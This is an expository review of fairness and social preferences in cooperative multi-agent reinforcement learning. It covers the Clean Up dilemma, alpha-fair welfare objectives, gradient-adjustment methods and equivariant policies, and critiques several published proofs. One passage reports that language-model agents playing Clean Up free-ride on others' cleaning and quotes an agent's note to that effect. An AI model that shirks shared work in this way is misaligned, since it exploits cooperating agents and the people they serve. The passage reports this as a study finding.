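# Social Preferences and Fairness in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning

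## Agents that learn together, and what alignment and fairness mean for them

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several agents, usually computer programs or robots, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent tries out actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. *FairTest* (Wang and Xie, 2026) lists traffic signals, warehouse robots, energy management and video streaming among the applications. In such settings the agents affect one another even if no one planned for it. For example, a traffic light that clears its own queue quickly may lengthen the queue at the next junction.

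Designers can make agents take account of one another in two broad ways. They can give each agent a social preference, a term in its objective that depends on how other agents fare. The best-known forms are social value orientation (an angle that sets how an agent weighs its own reward against that of others) and inequity aversion (a penalty for earning less or more than others). Or they can train the whole group on a welfare function, which combines all agents' returns into one score, and choose one that favours even sharing. Inverse reinforcement learning, a related line of work, instead infers an agent's rewards from its observed behaviour.

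### Markov games, own reward and return

The usual model of agents that learn together is the Markov game. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) defines it for N agents and a finite number of states. At each step, every agent observes part of the current state and chooses an action. The joint action and chance determine the next state, and each agent receives a reward that may depend on the state and on everyone's actions. An agent learns by changing its policy, the rule that gives the probability of each available action for each observation.

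An agent's own reward is what it receives from the environment, before anyone adds a social term to represent concern for others. The literature has no settled name for it. Hughes and colleagues call it "extrinsic" and use "intrinsic" for the social term, while Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, use "intrinsic" for the agent's own reward. The own reward measures how well an agent did, but explaining why it learned what it did also requires the social term.

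The return is the sum of an agent's rewards over an episode, that is, over one play of the game from start to finish. Researchers often let later rewards count for less:

return of agent i = r_i(0) + γ·r_i(1) + γ²·r_i(2) + …

Here r_i(t) is the reward at step t, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, an apple received 100 steps from now counts for about 0.37 of an apple now, so discounting favors work that is rewarded sooner. Learning is also harder because the best policy for one agent changes as the other agents learn and change theirs.

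Games differ in how far the agents' interests coincide. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) places them on a range from pure common interest, where whatever raises one agent's payoff also raises the others', to pure conflict, where one agent's gain is always another's loss. Mixed-motive games, where interests partly agree and partly clash, occupy the broad middle. *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020) gives the card game Hanabi as an example of common interest, Go as one of conflict and the Prisoner's Dilemma as one of mixed motives. Dafoe and colleagues point to a catalogue of the 144 distinct games for two players with two strategies each, in which the overwhelming majority of games leave the players some common interest.

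A fully cooperative team is a group of agents trained on one common objective, such as the sum of their individual rewards. The term describes the training rather than the environment, so the same game can be a team problem in one study and a mixed-motive game in another. This affects how to interpret a successful result. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) reports that optimising all the agents jointly produced cooperation in a ten-agent game, but that the result is not an equilibrium for self-interested agents. In an equilibrium, no agent can do better by changing only its own policy, so here an agent that switched to pursuing its own reward could gain by dropping its share of the work.

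### Clean Up

The game was Clean Up, where most of the ideas in this field are easiest to see. In the version that Hughes and colleagues describe, five agents move around a grid that contains an apple field and a river some distance away. An agent receives a reward of 1 for each apple it collects. Waste appears in the river with probability 0.5 at every step until it covers 40% of the water. Apples grow more slowly as waste builds up, and they stop growing at the saturation point. The game starts just past that point, so no apples grow until an agent clears some of the waste.

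Agents get no reward for cleaning the river, and they have to leave the apples to do it because the cleaning action reaches only a short distance. They can also fine one another, which takes 1 from the reward of the agent that imposes the fine and 50 from the reward of the agent that receives it. An agent does best by staying among the apples as long as others keep the river clean, but if all the agents do this, none of them gets any reward.

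A game with this structure is a sequential social dilemma. The definition in Hughes and colleagues divides policies into cooperating and defecting ones and compares average returns. Let R_c(k) be the average return of the cooperators when k of the N agents cooperate, and R_d(k) that of the defectors. Three conditions must hold:

1. Universal cooperation beats universal defection: R_c(N) > R_d(0).
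2. Universal cooperation also beats being a cooperator whom defectors exploit.
3. Defection tempts at one end of the scale at least. Either R_d exceeds R_c when few agents cooperate ("fear": a lone cleaner works for the others) or it does so when many cooperate ("greed": with the river clean, why leave the orchard?).

Nobody can work out these curves for Clean Up by hand, so Hughes and colleagues measured them. They forced some agents to free-ride by removing their cleaning action, and gave the others a small share in the group's reward so that they would clean. They then trained both and plotted the returns. They write that the resulting curves "prove" the dilemma. The curves measure only the policies that this training produced, though the pattern is what one would expect from the rules. Agents that learned only from their own reward failed to find good outcomes for the group.

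The rules vary from study to study, which makes scores hard to compare. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) deducts 1 point for each use of the cleaning beam, so agents lose points by cleaning instead of just earning nothing. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) do not tell agents which combinations of tools remove which kinds of waste, so the agents must first discover this. They test eight current language models. Each model plays in a team of five copies of itself for five trials on the same map, and carries written notes from one trial to the next.

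Those teams still do not fully resolve the dilemma. Guo and colleagues track the "effective number of cleaners", which is 5 when all five agents clean equally and 1 when a single agent does all the cleaning. This number fell over the trials for nearly every model. One agent wrote in its notes, "I can rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting." In a mixed team of five different models, Claude Opus 5.5 kept cleaning while two others almost stopped, and its return fell far below what it had received in a team of its own copies. The evidence is thin in that it covers only three sampled configurations per model. These models also adapt through their notes and receive no training in the game, but their free-riding is the same as that of the 2018 agents.

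### Two questions under one word

"Value alignment" covers two questions in this literature, and an answer to one is no answer to the other.

The older question is whether an agent pursues what its human principal wants, where the principal is the person or organisation it acts for. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) draws out the parallel with the principal-agent problem in economics. The standard failure is a poorly or incompletely defined objective, which leads the agent to optimise something other than what its designers meant. The newer question is whether agents with different principals, or simply different rewards, manage to cooperate. Dafoe and colleagues distinguish "vertical" coordination problems, in which one party has clear priority over the other, from "horizontal" ones, in which there are several principals and the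 preferences of all of them count.

In Clean Up, each agent can be aligned with its own user while the group fails. Suppose five households each send a robot to the orchard to bring home apples. Each robot stays among the trees and never cleans. Every robot is always doing what its household asked, yet all five households go hungry. Agents can also cooperate well and be misaligned. *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which agents share the objective of delivering aid effectively. They could work together smoothly and still distribute the aid with a bias, or ignore a country's sovereignty.

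Most research on fairness and social preferences addresses the horizontal question of how agents affect each other as they pursue their own rewards, which it takes as given. Inverse reinforcement learning also bears on the vertical question of whether an agent serves the person it acts for, since an agent can hardly do so if it has misunderstood what that person wants.

### What a high team return leaves open

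Designers usually judge a group by its team return, the sum of its members' returns, which doesn't show how those returns are divided. Wang and Xie give the example of a fleet of service robots that completes every request while one robot stands idle for the whole episode. Averaging over episodes hides even more, because a robot that idles on Monday and does double work on Tuesday looks fairly treated over the two days.

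Experiments support this. McKee and colleagues trained agents in HarvestPatch, a game related to Clean Up in which apples regrow only near other apples, so overpicking a patch destroys it permanently. Populations consisting only of altruists, which care about the reward of others, had the highest total reward of any population, averaging 1552.7 compared with 587.6 for selfish populations. However, their equality score was only 0.29, compared with 0.90 for selfish populations, where 1 means identical rewards and 0 means that one agent takes everything. Most of the altruists held back from eating apples, and a few agents ate what the others had left.

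An unequal outcome does not guarantee a high total return. Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, trained seven agents in Clean Up on the plain sum of returns. Only two of them learned to harvest, and the group ate about 40 apples per episode. The same agents, trained on an objective that rewards even sharing, ate about 120. The first group therefore fell far short of maximizing the sum, and its inequality is better evidence of stalled learning than of what maximizing the sum requires. A high total does not imply unfairness either. In the language-model teams of Guo and colleagues, the model with the highest return also had one of the most even distributions. Hughes and colleagues conclude that no single number can describe a group with mixed motives, and they report equality, the timing of rewards and the amount of waste cleaned alongside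 the total.

In *Survey on Fair Reinforcement Learning*, Gajane, Saxena and colleagues (2022) distinguish societal fairness, which concerns discrimination by race, gender or age, from fairness in allocating resources. Researchers who study groups of learning agents almost always mean the second kind. Fairness also depends on what the agents are sharing. If five agents eat the same number of apples but one did all the cleaning, they have shared the rewards equally but not the work.

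A high team return leaves the vertical question open for a different reason, which is that the return counts only the rewards the designers wrote down. If the orchard's owner also cares about keeping the grass untrampled, but no reward reflects this, the return can rise while the owner becomes less satisfied, and dividing the same rewards more fairly would not help.

Later sections compare definitions of fairness by applying their formulas to the same two possible outcomes of an episode with two agents. In the split (3, 9), the first agent has a return of 3 and the second a return of 9, for a total of 12. In the split (5, 5), each agent has a return of 5, for a total of 10.

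### How researchers check their claims

Claims about fair or socially minded agents rest on five kinds of check, which differ a good deal in what they can establish.

A proof establishes what follows from its assumptions, but not whether those assumptions hold in a given system. It also doesn't show that a learning algorithm will reach the behaviour in question unless the theorem covers learning too. For example, Xu and colleagues derive the direction in which an agent should adjust its policy to improve their fair objective, assuming that all rewards are positive. The fines in Clean Up's original rules would break that assumption. Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that they have not proved that training converges to an equilibrium.

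A training run shows only that a particular algorithm, with particular settings, reached some outcome in a particular environment. The outcome might not recur elsewhere, and without comparison runs we can't tell which part of the setup produced it. Xu and colleagues' experiment used short episodes of 100 steps, and they concede that seven agents were too few to make the apples truly scarce.

In a recovery test, the experimenter builds agents with known preferences and checks whether an inference method can recover those preferences from behaviour alone. Success shows that the method works on the kind of behaviour its model describes, but not that people or deployed systems have preferences of that form. Villin and Dimitrakakis, who test their methods this way, assume among other things that agents know each other's own rewards and that an agent is equally altruistic towards everyone. They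 stress the importance of such modelling, because the same action may come from a desire to help, to harm or to manipulate.

Comparing agents with people can show whether the agents reproduce a pattern in human behaviour, but not whether the pattern has the same cause in both or whether people would accept such agents. Hughes and colleagues used the Dictator game, in which one person decides how much of a sum to give to a stranger. Most people give between 10% and 50%, whereas pure self-interest predicts that they would give nothing. In a grid version of the game, agents with an aversion to being ahead gave apples away to their own disadvantage. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review, calls for the field to move beyond theory and simulation to more empirical research with humans, which suggests that such comparisons are too rare.

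The last kind of check looks for problems in a finished policy. Wang and Xie's program runs a trained team for up to 18,000 episodes, steers the search towards episodes that seem likely to be unfair, and records those in which the evenness of rewards falls below a threshold. Each recorded episode disproves the claim that the team always shares fairly. However, their number does not show how often unfairness occurs in ordinary use, and finding none would not prove that the team is fair.

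## What has been proved about fair group objectives

Designers who train a group on a welfare function can choose one that favours even sharing. Xu and colleagues list three conditions for a fair welfare function. Its value should rise when one agent gains and nobody loses, should not depend on which agent receives which return, and should not fall when a better-off agent transfers part of its return to a worse-off one, as long as the transfer does not reverse their ranking.

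These conditions rank (6, 6) at least as high as (3, 9), because the only change is a transfer of 3 from the second agent to the first. They do not rank (5, 5) against (3, 9), because (5, 5) is more even but lowers the total return from 12 to 10. How much total return a group should give up for a more even split is a separate choice, which is made by choosing a welfare function.

### The α-fair family

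Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026), in *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*, borrow a family of formulas from computer networking, where engineers use it to divide bandwidth between users. If x_i is the return of agent i, the score of the group is

sum over all agents of x_i^(1−α) / (1−α), or the sum of ln x_i when α = 1

The fairness exponent α is zero or more. At α = 0 the score is the plain sum. As α goes to infinity, only the return of the worst-off agent matters. The two splits score as follows:

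| α | (3, 9) | (5, 5) | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 10 | (3, 9) |
| 1 | ln 27 = 3.30 | ln 25 = 3.22 | (3, 9) |
| 2 | −0.44 | −0.40 | (5, 5) |
| infinity (worst-off return) | 3 | 5 | (5, 5) |

The ranking flips at an α of about 1.26. At α = 1, the objective is called proportional fairness or Nash welfare, and it ranks splits by the product of the agents' returns. Here it still favours the split in which one agent gets three times as much as the other, although researchers often describe it as a balance between efficiency and fairness.

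Other families of objectives can also be adjusted to give more or less weight to worse-off agents. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the generalized Gini welfare function, which sorts the returns from lowest to highest and gives the largest weight to the lowest. With two agents and weights that add up to 1, (5, 5) scores highest once the worse-off agent's weight exceeds two thirds.

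### Why a fair score is harder to train on

The plain sum of the agents' returns equals the return of their summed rewards, so a designer can give the team the total reward at every step and use a standard algorithm.

A sum of logarithms of the agents' total rewards cannot be split into a sum of rewards from each step. Going from 3 apples to 4 adds ln(4/3) = 0.29 to the score, while going from 9 to 10 adds only ln(10/9) = 0.11. An apple's value therefore depends on everything else the agent can expect to collect. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that this prevents the direct use of dynamic programming and temporal-difference learning. Both methods value a state by adding the next reward to the value of the state that follows, which works only if the objective is a sum of rewards.

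The usual workaround is to use the slope of the α-fair score. If an agent's expected return is V, a small gain for that agent raises the score by about 1/V^α times the gain. With returns of 3 and 9, a small gain for the first agent counts three times as much as an equal gain for the second at α = 1, and nine times as much at α = 2. An algorithm can weight each agent's return by 1/V^α, improve the weighted sum a little, estimate the returns again, update the weights and repeat.

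### Fair on average or fair in every episode

Returns vary from one episode to the next, so a designer must also choose between scoring the average returns and averaging the scores. Suppose one team produces (3, 9) on Monday and (9, 3) on Tuesday, while another produces (5, 5) on both days. At α = 2, the first team's average returns of (6, 6) score −0.33, which is higher than the second team's −0.40. If we instead average the two days' scores, the first team gets −0.44 and the second team, still at −0.40, ranks higher.

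Researchers disagree about whether to average the scores of individual episodes or to score the average returns. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) argues for averaging the scores, because a policy can otherwise count as fair when it is unfair in every episode. Its example is a policy that yields (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability, so one of the two users gets nothing in each episode. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that only the score of the average returns properly guarantees fair treatment.

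The first position has one mathematical advantage. Fair welfare functions such as the sum of logarithms are concave, so each extra unit of return adds less than the one before. For such functions, the average welfare score across episodes never exceeds the welfare score of the average returns (Jensen's inequality). A team that scores well episode by episode therefore scores at least as well on its average returns, but the reverse does not hold. The stricter, per-episode standard is not always worth having, because households that can store apples lose little by taking turns, though those that must eat every day need a fair share every day.

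Being fair every time is a stricter standard than being fair on average, and it is harder to meet. *Fair Prophets* (2026) compares the two for an allocator that divides its budget as offers arrive and cannot take back a decision. Fairness on average only requires the allocator to balance what agents can expect to gain, while fairness every time also requires it to track how much budget remains for values it has not yet seen.

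The same choice comes up within an episode. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) notes that designers have traditionally judged welfare at a single point in time. *Remembering to Be Fair* (2023) describes several ways to combine scores from different time steps, such as averaging them or keeping only the last. If two agents take turns eating one apple per step, the worst-off agent's reward is 0 at every step, but after ten steps each agent has eaten five apples.

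Both methods by Xu and colleagues score each agent's expected return over the whole episode, separately for each starting state, and then average the scores over starting states. An agent that does badly because it starts far from the apples therefore lowers the score, while bad luck later in the episode doesn't, because it is averaged out in the expected return.

### Altruism on a logarithmic scale

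In *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, Xu and colleagues give each agent its own objective instead of one for the team. If λ is the agent's altruism level (the paper writes it as α), then

objective of agent i = ln x_i + λ · (sum of ln x_j over the other agents)

The weight λ multiplies the logarithms of the other agents' returns. At λ = 0 an agent considers only its own return, and at λ = 1 all agents maximise the same sum of logarithms, so they form a fully cooperative team. Values of λ are not comparable with weights in methods that weight the returns themselves.

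The first theorem concerns one-shot games in which two players each cooperate or defect. Let R be the payoff to each when both cooperate, T the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, and S the payoff of the cooperator in that case. Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth (1 + λ) ln R and defecting is worth ln T + λ ln S. When T exceeds R, mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium if

λ ≥ (ln T − ln R) / (ln R − ln S)

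For example, with T = 5, R = 4 and S = 1 the threshold is 0.16, so a little altruism is enough to make mutual cooperation an equilibrium. But the theorem does not show that the players will cooperate. If each player gets 2 when both defect, mutual defection remains an equilibrium until λ reaches about 0.76, and between 0.16 and 0.76 the players could settle on either equilibrium.

The threshold also depends on where the payoff scale starts. Adding 10 to every payoff in the example raises the threshold to 0.29, although each player still gains and loses the same amounts. If cooperating yields (5, 5) while exploiting the other player yields (3, 9), the threshold is 1.15. Each player would have to care more about the other than about itself, because the sum of logarithms is higher for (3, 9) than for (5, 5).

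For games with many steps, the method replaces payoffs with expected returns. It estimates each agent's advantage, which is how much better a joint action turned out for that agent than the current policies do on average. It then divides each advantage by that agent's expected return from the start of the episode, multiplies the terms of all agents except the one being updated by λ, and adds the results. The agent being updated makes its action more likely if the sum is positive and less likely if it is negative.

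A second theorem shows that this procedure follows the true gradient of the agent's objective, which is the direction of fastest improvement for a very small change in its policy. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, positive and bounded rewards, and policies that vary smoothly with their parameters. The gradient holds only while the other agents' policies stay fixed, but in practice all the agents learn at once, from estimated returns. The algorithm behind the main results also inserts the fair advantage into PPO, a popular training method that limits how much a policy changes per update. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved this combination sound.

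The Clean Up experiment in which the fair objective tripled the apple harvest used λ = 1. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when all agents receive the same amount, was nearly 0.8 for the plain sum. Its maximum with seven agents is 0.86.

However, in a comparison of altruism levels, λ = 0.7 gave the most apples and λ = 1 did worst on both apples and equality, though Gini coefficients stayed between about 0.05 and 0.2 throughout. The paper's explanation is that fully altruistic agents get credit for apples they had no part in producing, which makes it hard to learn which of their own actions help. If that is right, the best λ depends both on how much the agents ought to care about each other and on how well the algorithm assigns credit.

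### Trust-region learning with a fair score

The second method, *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*, offers what the first lacks, a proof that covers the learning process. All agents maximise one α-fair score, computed on expected returns plus a small positive constant ν. The constant keeps the score finite for an agent that receives nothing. Each round of training has four steps:

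1. Compute every agent's expected return V and its advantages under the current policies.
2. Divide each agent's advantage by (ν + V)^α and add up the results to get a "fair advantage" for the group.
3. Put the agents in a random order.
4. Let each agent in turn choose the policy that gives the highest expected fair advantage, taking into account the new policies of the agents before it, minus a penalty for moving away from its old policy.

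The penalty is a constant C times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Xu and colleagues prove that the group's score rises by at least the sum of these penalised terms. An agent can get a term of zero by keeping its old policy, so the best term it can get is never negative and the group's score never falls. They also prove that the score converges and that any policies the process settles on form an equilibrium.

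This is an equilibrium for the group's objective, meaning that no single agent can raise the fair score by changing its policy alone. An agent that cleans the river all day might still collect more apples for itself by stopping. The team could also be stuck with a mediocre arrangement if reaching a better one requires two agents to change at the same time.

One step of the published proof wrongly treats an average over the states that a new policy visits as an average over the states that the old policy visits, and the two generally differ. The conclusion still holds because an earlier step shows that no agent can improve the fair advantage in any state, so it does not matter which states the average covers.

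The theorem's assumptions limit it more than this slip does. It requires finitely many states and actions, positive bounded rewards, exact values for all returns and advantages, and agents that see the full state. Every agent must also give every action at least a small probability.

The exact procedure would still be very slow. For two agents with α = 1, ν = 0.1, a discount factor of 0.99 and advantages no larger than 1, the formula for C gives about 8.8 million. Policies could hardly change under a penalty that large, so the two practical algorithms drop the penalty. One caps the average change in each policy, and the other limits updates the way PPO does. Both estimate returns with neural networks, and the proof doesn't cover either algorithm.

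Xu and colleagues tested α at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 in Clean Up and in Common Harvest, where apples regrow near other apples, as in HarvestPatch. Episodes lasted 500 steps. In Common Harvest, the fair algorithms gathered slightly more apples than the same algorithms trained on the plain sum, and divided them more evenly. Inequality was mostly lower at higher α. In Clean Up, the fair algorithms gathered barely more apples, and every algorithm ended up with about 200 cleaning actions per episode.

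The February results gave reason to rerun the plain sum with a stronger training algorithm. When the June experiment did this, most of the earlier threefold advantage in apples disappeared, but the advantage in equality remained. The comparison is not clean, because the two experiments also differ in episode length, but it supports the view that the first plain-sum team's learning had stalled.

The new algorithms, which have the proven guarantee, did not perform better either. The older fair algorithm, which lacks it, collected at least as many apples as they did in Common Harvest and seemed to do better in Clean Up. The plots show variation along the training curve rather than across repeated runs, so small differences are hard to trust.

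### Adjusting gradients that conflict

In *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*, Kim and Sycara (2025) train agents without a welfare function. Each agent tracks two objectives, its own expected return and the group's average expected return. It computes a gradient for each objective, the direction in which a small change to the agent's policy parameters raises that objective fastest.

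If the two gradients broadly agree, the agent follows a weighted mix of them, with weight β on the group's. If they conflict and the agent's return is below the group average, it follows its own gradient after removing the part that would lower the average. If they conflict and its return is above the average, it follows the group's gradient after removing the part that would lower its own return.

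Suppose an agent that is behind has the gradient (2, 0) for its own return and (−1, 1) for the group's. The two gradients conflict because their inner product is negative (−2). Removing the part of the agent's own gradient that opposes the group's leaves (1, 1). A very small step in this direction still raises the agent's own return, and it leaves the group average unchanged because the direction is at right angles to the group's gradient.

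Kim and Sycara's first theorem states that, with smooth objectives and small enough steps, neither objective ever decreases. The proof doesn't quite establish this, because moving at right angles to a gradient leaves the objective unchanged only to a first approximation. If the objective curves downward in that direction, any nonzero step can lower it slightly.

The theorem also covers only one agent's step, but the paper interprets it as showing that all agents' returns improve together. This cannot be true in general. If one agent gains while the group average stays the same, the others together lose the same amount. Fairness may require this redistribution, but it does not improve every agent's return.

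By the second theorem, the agents' returns all converge to the group average if the steps shrink suitably and conflicts keep recurring as long as returns are unequal. Kim and Sycara concede that conflicts may not recur in practice.

A further problem arises when the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions. Suppose the group is near (3, 9), and the first agent can move it towards (5, 5) by changing a single parameter. This would raise the agent's own return but lower the group average from 6 towards 5. Removing the harmful part of the gradient then leaves a gradient of zero, so the agent stays where it is, and neither the conflict nor the gap is ever resolved. The proof does not cover this case because it assumes that the adjusted gradient never becomes very small. Policies with thousands of parameters will rarely face exact opposition, but the theorem does not hold as stated.

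The experiments are more encouraging. Kim and Sycara used three games that they had made deliberately lopsided. In Unfair Coins, two agents earn 1 for any coin, but taking a coin of the other agent's colour costs that agent 2, and 15 out of 16 coins are green. In Cleanup and Harvest, two of the four agents start closer to the apples than the others do. The Gini coefficients, averaged over four runs, were:

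| Training method | Unfair Coins | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group average only | 0.474 | 0.558 | 0.182 |
| Own return only | 0.509 | 0.522 | 0.136 |
| Inequity aversion | 0.122 | 0.536 | 0.087 |
| Fixed weighting of the two gradients | 0.048 | 0.266 | 0.146 |
| Conflict-aware adjustment | 0.010 | 0.223 | 0.093 |

In Cleanup, conflict-aware agents earned about as much on average as agents trained only on the group average, and their worst-off member did better than under any other method. In Harvest, inequity-averse agents shared slightly more evenly but performed poorly overall. Much of the benefit in Cleanup came from mixing the two gradients, since a fixed weighting alone reduced inequality from 0.558 to 0.266. Handling conflicts lowered it further to 0.223, a small difference given only four runs.

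### What the designer still has to supply

Both methods that train on a fair score need positive returns, so fines remain a problem for them. Adding the constant ν to the returns solves this only if ν is larger than the biggest possible loss, and a large ν weakens the preference for equality. At α = 2, the score is higher for (5, 5) than for (3, 9) only when ν is less than 3. The conflict-aware method does not need positive returns in training, but the α-fair scores that Kim and Sycara use to evaluate it do.

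Errors in estimated returns matter most for the worst-off agents. If an agent's true expected return is 1 and the estimate is 0.5, its weight is twice what it should be at α = 1 and four times what it should be at α = 2 (ignoring ν). Xu and colleagues found that training deteriorated when α exceeded 1, and they attributed this to the growing influence of the agents that learn worst. For α = 1.5 in Clean Up, they had to cut the permitted policy change in one algorithm to a tenth of the usual size, and the number of apples collected still dropped sharply with the other algorithm.

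The theorems also assume a fixed set of agents who all follow the prescribed rule. None of the results covers a team that gains a member after training, or one in which a single agent goes back to pursuing its own reward.

Someone has to choose α, or β in the conflict-aware method. In these papers the researchers chose the values themselves, partly by which ones trained well. Kim and Sycara set β to 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8 in their three games, and found that values between 0.7 and 0.8 worked best in Harvest. This is a reasonable way to tune an algorithm, but it gives little evidence of how much equality the people whom the agents serve would want. The values that train well may not be the ones those people would choose. For example, of the values of α that Xu and colleagues tested, only 1.5 ranks (5, 5) above (3, 9), and it was also the one that made training unstable.

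## Experiments on sharing work and reward within one team

Agents with a common goal have no reason to exploit each other, but they still have to divide the jobs. Some jobs take more effort than others, and some earn none of the reward an observer would count. If five robots pool their apples, the team may do equally well whether they take turns working at the river or leave one robot there permanently.

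### How a shared reward produces fixed roles

In *Cooperative Multi-Agent Fairness and Equivariant Policies*, Grupen, Selman and Lee (2022) trained three identical pursuers to catch an evader that flees at a speed of 1.0. In one version each pursuer was rewarded only for its own captures, and in the other each received the team's total reward. During training the pursuers' speed dropped from 1.2 to 0.4. At 1.0 or below, they can no longer catch the evader by running straight at it, so they have to corner it together.

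At that point the pursuers with individual rewards began to fail, while those with the shared reward kept catching the evader even when they moved at half its speed. They did this by specialising, with two of them herding the evader towards the third, which made most of the captures. The rules gave that agent no special role. The role probably arose because learning amplifies small chance differences. Once one pursuer is slightly better at finishing the chase, the team gains most if the others drive the evader towards it.

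Whether this is unfair depends on what counts as the reward. All three pursuers received the same reward in training, so by that measure they were equal. Grupen and colleagues credit each capture to the agent that made it, which makes the split very uneven. The uneven split would matter if, for example, each pursuer belonged to a different owner who earned money per capture.

Individual rewards did not reliably prevent the problem either. At speeds between 0.9 and 0.6, one pursuer made most of the remaining captures. The others never received a reward and gradually lost even the ability to chase.

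The training algorithm also affects the roles. In *Skill-Aligned Fairness in Multi-Agent Learning for Collaboration in Healthcare*, Ekpo, La and colleagues (2025) built a simulated hospital in which three agents resuscitate a patient. With no fairness term, the algorithms IQL and VDN divided the work very unevenly, while MAPPO divided it evenly. In the version where agents never tire, MAPPO's even split means little, because it completed the chest compressions in at most 15% of episodes. But when compressions used energy and the agents had to take turns, MAPPO succeeded in 57% to 97% of episodes, depending on the team, and its workload reportedly stayed balanced.

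### Equal work, equal reward and equal treatment of groups

An experiment on fairness within a team can compare how much work the agents do, how much reward they get, or how well one group of agents does relative to another. A team can be fair in one of these respects and unfair in the others. Suppose the returns are (3, 9) and the second agent cleared three times as much waste as the first. Rewards and work are both unequal, but the agents get the same reward per load of waste. Returns of (5, 5) would equalise the rewards but give the second agent less per load than the first.

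Comparing groups can hide differences between individuals. If two slow agents have returns of 3 and 9, and two fast agents also have 3 and 9, the groups have the same average return, even though one agent in each group gets three times as much as the other.

### A controller that switches between taking and holding back

Jiang and Lu (2019), in *Learning Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems*, aimed at equal rewards. In their method, FEN, each agent tracks its own average reward so far, u, and the average over all agents, ū. It then learns from

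fair-efficient reward = (ū / c) / (0.1 + |u/ū − 1|)

where c is the largest reward an agent can get in one step. The result rises with the group's average and falls as the agent moves away from that average in either direction.

If two agents average 3 and 9, each is 50% away from the mean of 6, so each gets 6/(0.1 + 0.5) = 10 (leaving out c). Averages of (5, 5) give each agent 50, and (2, 2) gives 20. The formula therefore gives a higher reward for (2, 2) than for (3, 9), even though both agents are better off with (3, 9). Jiang and Lu prove that optimal policies waste none of the resource, but the proof assumes that agents can divide it in any proportion over unlimited time.

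A single policy struggled to learn from this reward, so each agent has a controller that picks one of four sub-policies every 25 or 50 steps. One sub-policy learns only from the agent's own reward. The other three get no reward from the environment and learn to behave differently from one another, which gives the controller alternatives. After training, agents below the average tended to use the self-interested sub-policy, and agents above it tended to use the others. In a game where agents hunt ghosts and grow with every catch, those other sub-policies kept away from the ghosts.

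The method was also tested in two other games. In job scheduling, four agents share a resource that only one can use at a time. In the manufacturing plant, five agents collect coloured gems and each makes a different part. A finished product needs one part from each agent. Variation in the table is the standard deviation of the agents' rewards divided by their mean, so 0 means that all agents receive the same reward.

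| Training method | Resource in use (scheduling) | Variation (scheduling) | Products (plant) | Variation (plant) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 96% | 1.57 | 19 | 0.38 |
| Average reward of the team | 84% | 0.75 | 9 | 0.63 |
| Fair-efficient reward, no controller | 57% | 0.22 | 15 | 0.18 |
| Fair-efficient reward with controller | 90% | 0.17 | 48 | 0.10 |

The plant is the only one of these games in which the agents make a product together, and sharing the average reward did worst there. One agent made 71 parts, but the team finished only nine products because another agent made only nine. Fairness helped here because the agents' jobs complement each other and spare parts are wasted. In job scheduling, where the jobs don't complement each other, the fairer method left the resource idle slightly more often than self-interested agents did.

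### Fairness to users instead of agents

Zimmer, Glanois and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Fair Policies in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, object that Jiang and Lu's method assumes equal access to resources. For example, a traffic light at a busy junction cannot match the waiting times at a quiet one. Zimmer and colleagues instead train agents to maximize a welfare function of the returns to users, who may be people or groups that the agents serve.

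Each agent has two networks. The self-oriented network learns to serve the agent's own users and outputs a probability for each action. The team-oriented network takes these probabilities, along with estimates of how neighbouring agents' users are doing, and learns to raise the welfare score. At the start of training, the agent nearly always acts on the self-oriented network, which makes sense because it must be able to collect something before it can share. The probability of using this network falls to zero by the halfway point of training, and the network then stops learning.

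In the ghost-hunting game, this design achieved higher total income and greater equality than a single network trained on the same welfare function. Performance dropped when the researchers replaced the self-oriented network with a random one, so the gain did not come merely from extra inputs.

They also simulated nine junctions, each with a learning traffic light. Lights that minimised only their own queues caused longer total waits than a fixed cycle. Lights trained on the generalized Gini welfare function, which favours the worst-off, had the shortest waits. Jiang and Lu's method failed to converge in this simulation. In a simulated data centre, a fixed rule that gave every host the same bandwidth was the most equal, but it carried less total traffic than most of the learned policies.

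The "users" in the traffic test were junctions, however, and the method assumes that each user depends on only one agent. A driver who crosses five junctions depends on five agents, and equal waits at every junction would still leave some drivers with much longer journeys than others. Zimmer and colleagues leave the case of users who depend on several agents to future work.

### Policies that swap when the agents swap

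To address the fixed roles in their chase, Grupen and colleagues made the joint policy equivariant, which means that swapping the agents swaps their actions. Suppose pursuer A is left of the evader and heads right, while pursuer B is below it and heads up. If they trade places, B must head right and A must head up. The researchers enforced this by giving all pursuers the same network parameters.

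The argument for equal treatment has two premises. The first is that the pursuers are identical, so the game unfolds the same way if they trade places and actions. The second is that every starting position is as likely as the same position with the pursuers swapped. Each episode in which A makes the capture is therefore matched by an equally likely one in which B does, so over many episodes an agent's share of the captures does not depend on its identity.

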